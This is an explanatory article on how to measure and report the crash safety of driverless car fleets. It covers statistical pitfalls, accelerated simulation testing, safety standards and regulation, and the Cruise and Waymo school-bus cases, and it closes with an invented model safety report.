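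Pooling all of a fleet's miles works for estimating its effect on crash numbers so far, but is much worse for detecting a bad release. Suppose a new version doubles Waymo's injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, and drives 10 million miles. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the all-time rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. An analyst who looked at those 10 million miles alone and raised an alarm at 12 or more crashes would catch the problem about 70% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if the crash rate had not changed. Ten million miles are nearly useless for detecting a change in serious-injury crashes, because even human drivers would have only about two over that distance.

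Scanlon and colleagues suggest publishing several reporting windows, such as one for each version, one for each fixed block of mileage and a rolling window of recent driving. Another option is to use all the miles but give recent ones more weight. They want analysts to choose the window before seeing the results.

Subtracting one Waymo data release from the next gives a rough estimate of recent performance. The company estimated that it had avoided 707 injury crashes by March 2026 and 841 by June, with an 82% reduction each time. Allowing for rounding, its injury crash rate from April to June was 80–86% below the benchmark, provided that Waymo didn't revise its older figures. The same subtraction suggests no new crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about eight expected at the benchmark rate, though police reports may still be missing. These figures show no sign of a recent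 decline in safety that the earlier miles would obscure.

### Crashes that come in groups

The Poisson model also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same tow truck minutes apart, which led to a software recall. If crashes always came in pairs, Waymo's 80 or so airbag crashes would be only 40 independent events, and the margin of error would grow from about 22% to 31%.

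A larger worry is an undiscovered flaw, because thousands of cars with the same software could all start making the same mistake at once, unlike human drivers. A past crash rate can't rule this out, even if its uncertainty interval is narrow.

The problem is worse in simulation tests because researchers often run the same scene many times. UniAD's collision rate of 66.7% on NeuroNCAP comes from 2,000 runs, which are variations on only 14 recorded drives. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if the runs were independent, and about 25 points in the extreme case where every run of a drive ended the same way. Researchers can account for this dependence by resampling whole drives instead of single runs when they calculate the margin of error.

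### Repeated looks and many subgroups

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single planned test. If a company tests its growing data five times at equal intervals and announces the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%. The usual remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and set a stricter threshold for each. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% per test keeps the total risk at 5%.

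By March, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta with no serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.2 over the same distance. Human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. By June that chance had fallen to 15%, and it would reach 5% at about 13.6 million miles if there were still no such crashes. Someone who kept checking a dozen cities for this result would eventually find one where it looked significant by chance. When Waymo published the March figures in June, it correctly claimed significance in Atlanta only for airbag and injury crashes.

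Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A simple but rather strict correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. The zero count in Los Angeles easily meets this stricter threshold, but the zero count in Austin does not. A non-significant result in a subgroup also doesn't prove that there was no benefit. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, a small difference that is consistent with either a real improvement or none.

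Scanlon and colleagues warn that more data also gives companies more results to choose from. They recommend publishing the benchmarks, the outcomes to be measured and a power analysis early, ideally before the fleet has driven any miles. Testing the data repeatedly can make a borderline difference appear significant, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one in Waymo's overall injury result, 182 crashes against 1,023 expected.

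### Different training seeds

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two seeds can produce controllers that drive quite differently. Suppose researchers train three copies of a controller with different seeds, test each on 10,000 scenes, and find collision rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. Pooling all 30,000 scenes gives a rate of 3%, plus or minus 0.2 points. But the 95% margin for the method's average rate, calculated from the spread between copies, is about 6.6 points.

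Training ten more copies would narrow that margin, but testing each copy on a million scenes would hardly change it. A paper that recommends a training method therefore needs copies trained from many seeds, while a company that deploys one trained network needs many tests of that network. The other copies matter to the company only when it retrains.

### Making rare crashes common

Simulation can reduce the amount of driving needed by producing dangerous situations more often than real traffic does. The raw collision rate in such a test is far too high, but importance weights correct it. If a situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, each crash counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a crash:

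$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test runs, and $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in a tenth of those. The test makes half of all encounters dangerous:

| Encounter | Share in normal traffic | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Crashes |
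|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Anything else | 99.99% | 50% | 1.9998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 2{,}000$, or one crash per 100,000 encounters, which matches the true rate. The margin of error is about 19%. Reaching similar precision by simulating normal traffic would take roughly 10 million encounters, about 5,000 times as many.

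Accelerated testing can also give badly wrong results if the tester misjudges where the danger lies. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a crash in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, which doubles its true crash rate. With only 1,000 ordinary runs, the test has a 99% chance of missing the fault, which leaves the estimate at half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of almost 2 pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. Almost any single test is therefore misleading, even though the average over many tests is correct.

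Long drives add another difficulty, because a drive's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, the product can range from 0.00003 to nearly 14,000, so a few drives can dominate the estimate.

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained a network to choose when the surrounding traffic makes a dangerous move and which move it makes. In most moments of a drive, nothing the other cars do could cause a crash, so the network learns nothing from those moments. The researchers removed them from the training data and connected the remaining critical moments. In the test, the other cars drive normally until a critical moment, so most of the step weights stay at 1.

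The team tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They found that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At the lower end, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would shrink to 8.8 million, which is easy to simulate. The estimate still applies to the traffic model that supplied $p(x)$, so an error in how often simulated drivers cut in directly affects the estimated crash rate.

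Feng's group at Tsinghua University later tried to make the dangerous behaviour more realistic. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pair a model of normal driving with a second network trained only on risky moments from human crash data. That network learns patterns in the relative position, heading and speed of two vehicles. When the simulator detects a risky situation, it adjusts the normal driving model until the other car's movements match a chosen pattern of risk.

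Lu and colleagues point out that safer automated cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Basing test scenes on human crashes addresses this problem by providing many more events, though they may not include the situations that a learned controller handles worst. Even if the scenes are realistic, testers don't yet have weights for how common each one is in real driving, so they can't turn collisions in these scenes into a crash rate.

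## From test results to a decision to deploy

A new driverless service has no crash record. Even a fleet with half the human rate of injury crashes needs to drive about 5 million miles to have a good chance of showing the difference, so someone has to approve those miles on other evidence. Schwall and colleagues list simulation, closed tracks and public roads as Waymo's three kinds of testing. Most of the early road testing had a trained operator at the wheel. A developer can also start with a few cars on easy streets, which limits the harm from any fault that testing missed.

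A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These tests can support that argument, although they can't measure the crash rate of a full fleet in advance.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in stated conditions, such as "this car can carry passengers without a driver in central Phoenix, except in heavy rain". Engineers divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. An invented safety case might include these:

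| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids crossing traffic | Collision rate in 50,000 simulated junction scenes | Simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones |
| The car stays stopped for school buses | Track tests and recorded encounters | Few encounters began from a side street |
| One failed computer can't leave the car out of control | Tests that switch off each computer | Both computers share a power supply |
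| The company will notice new problems | Monitoring plan and audits | Outsiders find problems first |

*Risk Management Core* (2023) divides the reasoning into a primary argument, which links the evidence to the claim, and a confidence argument for trusting that evidence. The confidence argument is needed partly because risk estimates depend on the experience of the engineers who make them. A collision rate belongs in the primary argument, but it supports very little without its margin of error, the rule for assigning fault and the checks on the simulator, which belong in the confidence argument.

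*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company decides whether to deploy. Waymo examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet, then holds a readiness review for each new area or set of conditions. Approval depends on whether the release would create an unreasonable risk. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the measures it used to grant approval.

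Waymo brings collision figures into this process through what it calls simulated deployments, such as its 2020 study of what would have happened if its operators had not taken over. But the published method doesn't set a collision rate above which Waymo would refuse a release. People at the company make the final decision using their judgement, so outsiders can check the kind of evidence used but not how strict the review was.

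### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 helps carmakers decide how rigorously to develop a part. Engineers suppose that the part malfunctions in a particular situation and give the hazard three scores:

- Severity, from S0 to S3, grades how badly people could be hurt.
- Exposure, from E0 to E4, grades how common the situation is. E4 means more than 10% of driving time and E3 means 1–10%. This differs from the exposure in a collision rate.
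- Controllability, from C0 to C3, grades how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers would manage it, and at C3, fewer than 90%.

A zero on any scale means that the hazard needs no special measures. For the rest, the standard has a lookup table that gives the same answer as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. Plausible scores for three faults would be:

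| Malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering locks at speed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Both headlights fail on an unlit road | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| The reversing camera freezes while parking | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | None |

This works well for a steering motor because engineers can write down what the motor must do, test many identical motors, and add a second one in case the first fails.

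A learned controller can cause a crash even when every part works. If it misjudges a gap and pulls out in front of a cyclist, nothing has malfunctioned under the standard's definition, and no written requirement covers every gap it might meet. Unlike random wear, the same misjudgement may occur in every car with the same software in the same situation, so adding a second copy of the network doesn't protect against it.

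The controllability score also loses most of its meaning when nobody is in the driver's seat. Other road users can still get out of the way, but a cautious engineer would give most hazards a 3. ISO 26262 remains useful for a robotaxi's brakes, wiring and computers.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, including hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a traffic light, that expose a weakness in the design. They then change the design, restrict where the car may drive, or show that the remaining risk is low enough.

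The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing known hazards shows whether a fix works. Finding unknown hazards takes varied road driving and broad simulation, but no amount of either, or of accelerated testing, proves that the search is complete.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. It lists the topics a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false.

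Suppose a developer claims that its car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 encounters without a violation to support the claim. Three violations in the first 1,000 encounters would refute it, even if nobody was hurt. Those violations would not affect the collision rate unless the car hit someone, such as a child crossing to the bus.

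### What regulators accept

None of the main new rules sets a maximum collision rate.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UK statement of safety principles | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Draft; consultation closed in September |
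| US federal rules | No standard for driving ability yet | NHTSA is developing one |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June. The new regulation, number 185 according to the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, applies in countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A companion global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

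Manufacturers will need a safety case, a safety management system and a process for monitoring cars in service. The Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely on these more than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No system could guarantee that if the requirement is read literally. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) warns that rules written with an absolute idea of safety can leave developers legally uncertain or keep the technology off the road. But the draft also allows some remaining risk if it isn't unreasonable, and requires the system to reduce the severity of collisions it can't avoid.

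*Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation paper, explains why none of the ten draft principles is numerical. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also arrive too late to help with the first approval. These are sound reasons not to require a particular crash rate for first approval, but they don't rule out requiring one once a fleet is large.

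Officials will look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is weaker for a learned controller than for a person. Someone who stops for one school bus will almost certainly stop for the next, but a network may not if the bus is at an unfamiliar angle.

Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Since no crash rate exists for such drivers, developers would probably have to use a reference driver model. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). It also expects the UN regulation to take effect early that year.

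In the United States, a company doesn't need federal approval of how its software drives before releasing it, although some states require permits. NHTSA can act after release if it finds a defect. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and objective tests for them before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA had planned to start by asking for public comment in October 2026.

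Objective tests would give manufacturers certainty, but a developer can train a network to pass a published test. The retrained openpilot, for example, did much better in its training simulator than in another. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the type of test but keeping the exact scenes secret.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require safety cases. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies wouldn't have to submit them routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 in February (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

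### Does a simulated collision rate predict a real one?

Most evidence before release comes from simulation, so its value depends on how closely the simulator matches the road. Engineers usually test the simulator's parts first. They give the same perception software real and simulated images and compare what it detects. They brake a real car on a track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. They also check whether simulated drivers have the same following distances and reaction times as real ones.

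Small errors in a simulator can decide whether a test records a collision. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 17 m away. If the simulated brakes slow it at 7 m/s², it stops after 16.1 m and the test records no collision. If the real brakes slow it at only 6 m/s², the car needs 18.8 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s, or 10 mph.

A simulator can be valid for one purpose and not for another. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal that would require manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's purpose and limits.

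The strongest test is to forecast one software version's collision rate, release that version and compare its actual rate with the forecast. Waymo's 2020 study allows only a loose comparison. Its data include eight real or simulated crashes with an airbag deployment in about 6.2 million miles, or 1.3 per million. The driverless fleet's actual rate up to June 2026 was 0.29 per million miles. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But Waymo changed its software many times in between and expanded to other cities, so the gap could reflect better driving or different streets. The simulation could also have overestimated crashes.

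Even a clean test would need a lot of driving. If a simulator predicted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the expected count over 10 million miles would be 6.7, and any count from 2 to 12 would be consistent with the forecast. Counting more common events, such as hard braking, would make the test quicker, but the link between those events and injuries would still be an assumption.

Other results suggest that the parts of a simulator differ greatly in quality. Replacing real camera images with simulated ones barely changed UniAD's open-loop collision rate, so the simulated images were adequate for that test. Simulated traffic is a bigger problem, since four simulators of the same junction produced widely different conflict counts.

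There is little published evidence that collision rates in simulation predict collision rates on the road. Simulation is much better for finding faults, and for comparing two versions of a controller, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions alike.

### Why a better average may not be enough

The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that even if these methods could prove that a company's cars would crash less often than human drivers, that wouldn't make the cars acceptably safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists several problems that a lower net risk does not resolve, including the transfer of risk from one group to another, negligent driving and fairness.

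An automated fleet can reduce total injuries while shifting risk from people in cars to pedestrians. For example, if human drivers injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, and an automated fleet injures 30 people in cars and 40 pedestrians over the same distance, total injuries fall by 30%, but injuries double among pedestrians, who never chose to use the service. The British safety charity RoSPA warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

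Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are even further below the human benchmark than its injury crashes overall. But the figures don't separate children near schools from adults at city crossings, and a fleet could be much safer for pedestrians overall without being safer for those children.

The negligence argument is about individual acts. A human driver who runs a red light can't avoid a penalty by showing twenty years without a crash. On this view, a company shouldn't be able to excuse dangerous behavior by its software by pointing to the fleet's average safety record.

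### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit the pedestrian. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

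A collision rate captures little of what went wrong in a crash. If another driver starts a crash involving a pedestrian, the rate counts one crash whether or not the automated car then drags the pedestrian. Grading crashes by injury helps only a little, because it doesn't separate injuries caused by the impact from those caused by the dragging.

The Cruise car pulled over, which is usually the right response to a minor collision, because its software had misunderstood the situation. ISO 21448 fits this failure better than ISO 26262. Cruise's safety case needed a claim that the car would not move with a person underneath it, and an average over millions of miles could not have replaced that claim.

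The Cruise case shows that regulators judge a company's honesty as well as its cars. It is less useful for testing whether a good average is enough, because nobody has shown that Cruise had one.

### Waymo and school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At the time, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

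The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would. Waymo announced a software recall in December. In its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company also said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

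The Austin school district said violations continued after the recall's software update. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 cars.

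Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may mean that a later fix worked, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

Of the three cases, this one best supports Koopman and Widen's argument. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these events added nothing to its collision rate. Waymo's cars had a very good pedestrian record but still repeatedly did something dangerous and illegal. A useful rate would divide these events by the number of stopped buses the cars met, which Waymo could publish.

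The case also shows that a regulator can treat a behaviour as "unacceptable at any rate" by requiring the company to fix it once it recurs, whatever the fleet's average, and to restrict the cars until the fix works. The regulator can't make a rate of exactly zero a condition of release, because no test can prove that a car will never pass a stopped bus.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

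Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. It estimated from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car reacted better than an attentive driver would have from the same position and speed.

NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph would bring a car to a complete stop from

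$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9\ \text{mph}$$

If the car had approached about 1 mph slower and braked equally hard at the same point, it could therefore have stopped just short of the child. The speeds are approximate and the child was moving, so the crash may still have been unavoidable. But the example shows why we can't judge whether the tested car's speed was right by comparing the car with a reference driver that starts at the same speed.

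One minor injury is consistent with Waymo's low pedestrian injury rate and is weak evidence of a defect on its own. It is useful for a safety case because it identifies a condition, a crowded street outside a school at drop-off time, for which the developer should be able to show specific evidence.

### The cost of delay

Demanding more evidence does harm if the cars are already safer than the drivers they would replace, because it delays their deployment. The UK government uses this argument against setting a standard higher than careful and competent driving, because it expects a higher standard to delay the road-safety benefits.

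Waymo's established fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. If average human drivers covered that distance instead, there would be about 640 more injury crashes a year by Waymo's benchmark, or about 160 by the Insurance Institute's city rates. A regulator who halted the whole fleet over school buses would probably cause more injuries than the halt prevented.

The argument is much weaker for a new system, because it assumes a benefit the developer has not yet demonstrated. A bad release can itself cause delay. Cruise's driverless service never recovered from the 2023 crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

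Regulators can also restrict where or when a system operates, rather than fully approving or banning it. Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at high speed, but continued to operate elsewhere. Austin's schools asked for a pause only around the start and end of the school day. If the pause lasted three hours on 180 days a year, it would cover about 6% of the year, so most of the benefit of Waymo's lower crash rate would remain.

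## What a credible safety report contains

The RAVE checklist is the most detailed guide to reporting the crash record of a driverless fleet. Some members of a working group wrote it after the group met in Washington in January 2024, and a journal published it a year later. Seven of the 15 authors worked for developers: four at Waymo, including the lead author, two at Cruise and one at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. Four came from insurers or the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and four from universities and research institutes.

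### Fifteen recommendations and the failures they prevent

Scanlon and colleagues sort their recommendations under quality, transparency and interpretation. The table groups them instead by the problem each one prevents, with checklist numbers in brackets.

| Failure | What the checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| The two crash rates count different things | Match the crashes, exposure and units (1). Prefer outcomes that people can observe directly, such as airbag deployments (3). Explain and justify any conversion of the raw data, such as an allowance for unreported crashes (4). |
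| Chance or one debatable choice produces the result | Try other assumptions, or lean against the automated system where a bias remains (2). Report the uncertainty (5). |
| Outsiders can't check the work | Name every data source (6). Summarise the fleet's data and the human data side by side (7). Describe the fleet and where it drove (8). Document each step of the analysis (9). List the limitations (10). |
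| The analyst picks the question after seeing the answer | Build on earlier studies and justify the choice of analyses (11). State a specific question (12). |
| Readers conclude more than the data support | Keep the conclusions within the study's design (13). Don't assume that results for minor crashes hold for serious ones (14). Give crashes per mile, not miles per crash (15). |

The twelfth recommendation includes two example questions. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" is too broad because it names no outcome, place or group of drivers. A better question is whether the system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area, because readers then know exactly what the study can answer.

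The second recommendation is to underestimate the safety of an automated system when researchers can't remove a bias. In an earlier study, Waymo's researchers counted a crash as police-reported even if the federal report listed police involvement as unknown. This caution suits a decision to approve a new system better than a decision to halt an established one, because an estimate that is deliberately too low also understates the safety lost by halting the system. A best estimate with a range around it works for both decisions.

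The 15 recommendations contain 43 specific items, of which 28 are "required" and 15 "recommended". Even the required items apply only where the data allow. Some ratings are surprisingly lenient. Correcting for differences in exposure is only recommended, so a study could meet every required item without adjusting for the streets where a fleet drives, as long as it discussed the possible bias. Naming the system under evaluation is also only recommended.

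The checklist covers crashes but not near misses or traffic violations, which it reasonably treats as a separate and complicated subject. A report could therefore follow all 15 recommendations without mentioning that the cars drive past stopped school buses.

### From checklist to international standard

Scanlon and colleagues say that the checklist is not a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a document on the same subject, and Waymo's researchers say the checklist was an important impetus for it. DIN, the German standards body, gives 28 January 2026 as the start of the work on its project page, *Road vehicles*. The document reached the working-draft stage on 18 June, according to ISO records, and has several stages left before publication.

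ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a field isn't ready for a full standard. The draft contains recommended practices for studying systems after deployment. It excludes simulation and any outcome other than a crash, so it will have the same gap as the checklist.

### What Waymo's researchers ask of developers

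In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues, all from Waymo, ask developers to publish their mileage whether or not a government requires it. They want enough detail to show where and when the cars drove and the type and severity of each crash. They also want developers to publish their benchmarks before the results and to justify the period each result covers.

They suggest outside scrutiny through peer review, sharing data with independent researchers, or joint studies with a credible partner. An auditor could also check whether a company's analysis followed good practice. One model for sharing data is PARTS, a partnership between the US government and carmakers that together hold nearly 70% of the American market. The carmakers send data on driver-assistance features to the non-profit MITRE Corporation, which protects their identities and trade secrets.

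According to the paper, Waymo is the only developer known to publish both mileage and crash data in a form researchers can combine. The paper therefore asks Waymo's competitors to do what Waymo already does. The request suits Waymo, but it is still right, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage. Waymo also doesn't fully follow its own advice, since its headline results pool all its driving to date and don't show recent months separately.

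### What the Insurance Institute asks of NHTSA

Teoh and colleagues want a federal crash file that researchers can download and use immediately. Their method required them to read every account, which will soon be impractical because NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable ADS crashes a year, more than five times as many as the Institute found in three and a half years of reports.

NHTSA had addressed several of their requests in May 2026, two months before their paper came out, when it answered public comments on the Standing General Order (SGO):

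| The Institute's request | What it would fix | NHTSA's position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage by month, place and type of operation | Only Waymo's crash rate can be calculated | Declined |
| Injuries on the police KABCO scale | The current labels don't match police records | Kept the current form |
| One record per crash, or a mark on the most complete one | Removing duplicates is slow and prone to error | Had already cut duplicate reporting, and will consider better ways to present the data |
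| No fully redacted accounts | Some crashes are impossible to classify | Kept companies' right to claim confidentiality, subject to review |
| Who was driving immediately before impact | The 30-second rule can include human driving | Kept the 30-second rule |

The Institute also asks for standard damage codes, since "minor damage" can mean a scratched bumper or a bent door, and for a clear distinction between remote driving and remote advice. States would need to have police record the coordinates of every crash so that researchers could match human drivers' crashes to a robotaxi's service area without guessing from place names.

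### What American rules require

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company may report more crashes simply because it drives more.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three of the published fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its approved conditions, and the written account. The agency removes the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number and gives the crash date as a month and year, so monthly mileage would be detailed enough to match the public crash data.

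NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency refuses to collect mileage under its crash-reporting order. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. The agency can still request mileage during an investigation. But mileage would also help it find defects. If a company's crash reports double in a month, the agency needs to know whether the cars drove twice as far or started driving worse.

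One of two planned rules that could change what companies report would make the SGO a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* said a proposal was expected in November 2025, but NHTSA still described it as planned in May 2026. Making the order permanent wouldn't by itself require companies to report mileage, though the public could ask for that again during the comment period. NHTSA also says it will keep considering the 30-second rule.

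The second rule concerns how to assess ADS performance. The rule's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's rule list includes the driving tests that NHTSA wants to develop and metrics to "predict and to track safety outcomes". Tracking crash rates would require a measure of exposure, so this rule is more likely than the first to make mileage public. However, it is at an early stage, and the first step is only a request for comments.

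NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making them more transparent, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). States can have their own reporting rules, but the agency wants federal requirements to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws.

### Is there a standard for simulation results?

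Research benchmarks seem to have no equivalent of the RAVE checklist. The ISO draft leaves simulation to other documents, which mostly guide companies developing a product. The nearest match is ISO/TS 21934-2, from 2024, which covers using simulation to predict how a safety technology will perform before its release. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* describes ISO/TS 5083 as guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems. ISO 34502 sets out a way to test systems with chosen scenarios, but iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* restricts it to limited-access highways.

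None of these specifies how a paper should count a collision on nuScenes or NAVSIM. Each benchmark's scoring code sets the counting rule, and research groups sometimes change the code. Most of the RAVE checklist would work for simulation with small changes, such as describing the simulated traffic instead of the fleet.

### A model report for a fleet

The following report is invented and starts with its definitions.

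| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the fleet have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets? |
| Event | A driverless car in traffic touches a person, vehicle or object and causes damage or injury. Each fleet car in a crash counts once. |
| Exposure | 10.0 million driverless miles in one city, January to June 2026, without freeways. The cars were empty for 4.5 million of those miles. |
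| Software | Version 5.1: 6.2 million miles, 7 injury crashes. Version 5.2: 3.8 million miles, 5 injury crashes. |
| Fault rule | Two outside reviewers apply state traffic law to the video, under instructions published in December 2025. |
| Human benchmark | Police records and official mileage for the same streets in 2024, published in December 2025. The injury rate includes a 47% increase for unreported crashes. |
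| Exclusions | Nine contacts: five on private property, three with a parked fleet car and one with a human driving. The mileage also leaves out private property and human driving. |
| Unresolved | One injury crash awaits a police report and may turn out to be serious. |

The severity classes below overlap, so a crash that sets off an airbag and hurts someone appears in both rows. The intervals use the exact Poisson method.

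| Severity class | All crashes | At fault | All crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage or injury | 96 | 19 | 9.6 (7.8 to 11.7) | None comparable | Not calculated |
| Any injury | 12 | 2 | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.1) | 3.0 | 60% lower (30% to 79% lower) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 6 | 1 | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.3) | 1.5 | 60% lower (13% to 85% lower) |
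| Serious injury or death | 0 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.37) | 0.2 | Not established (100% lower to 84% higher) |

The definitions let readers check how much the 60% reduction in injury crashes depends on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark falls from 3.0 to about 2.0, and the fleet's rate is only 41% lower, with an interval from 70% lower to 3% higher. A credible report would include this caveat next to the headline figure. The airbag result is the safer headline because it doesn't use the adjustment.

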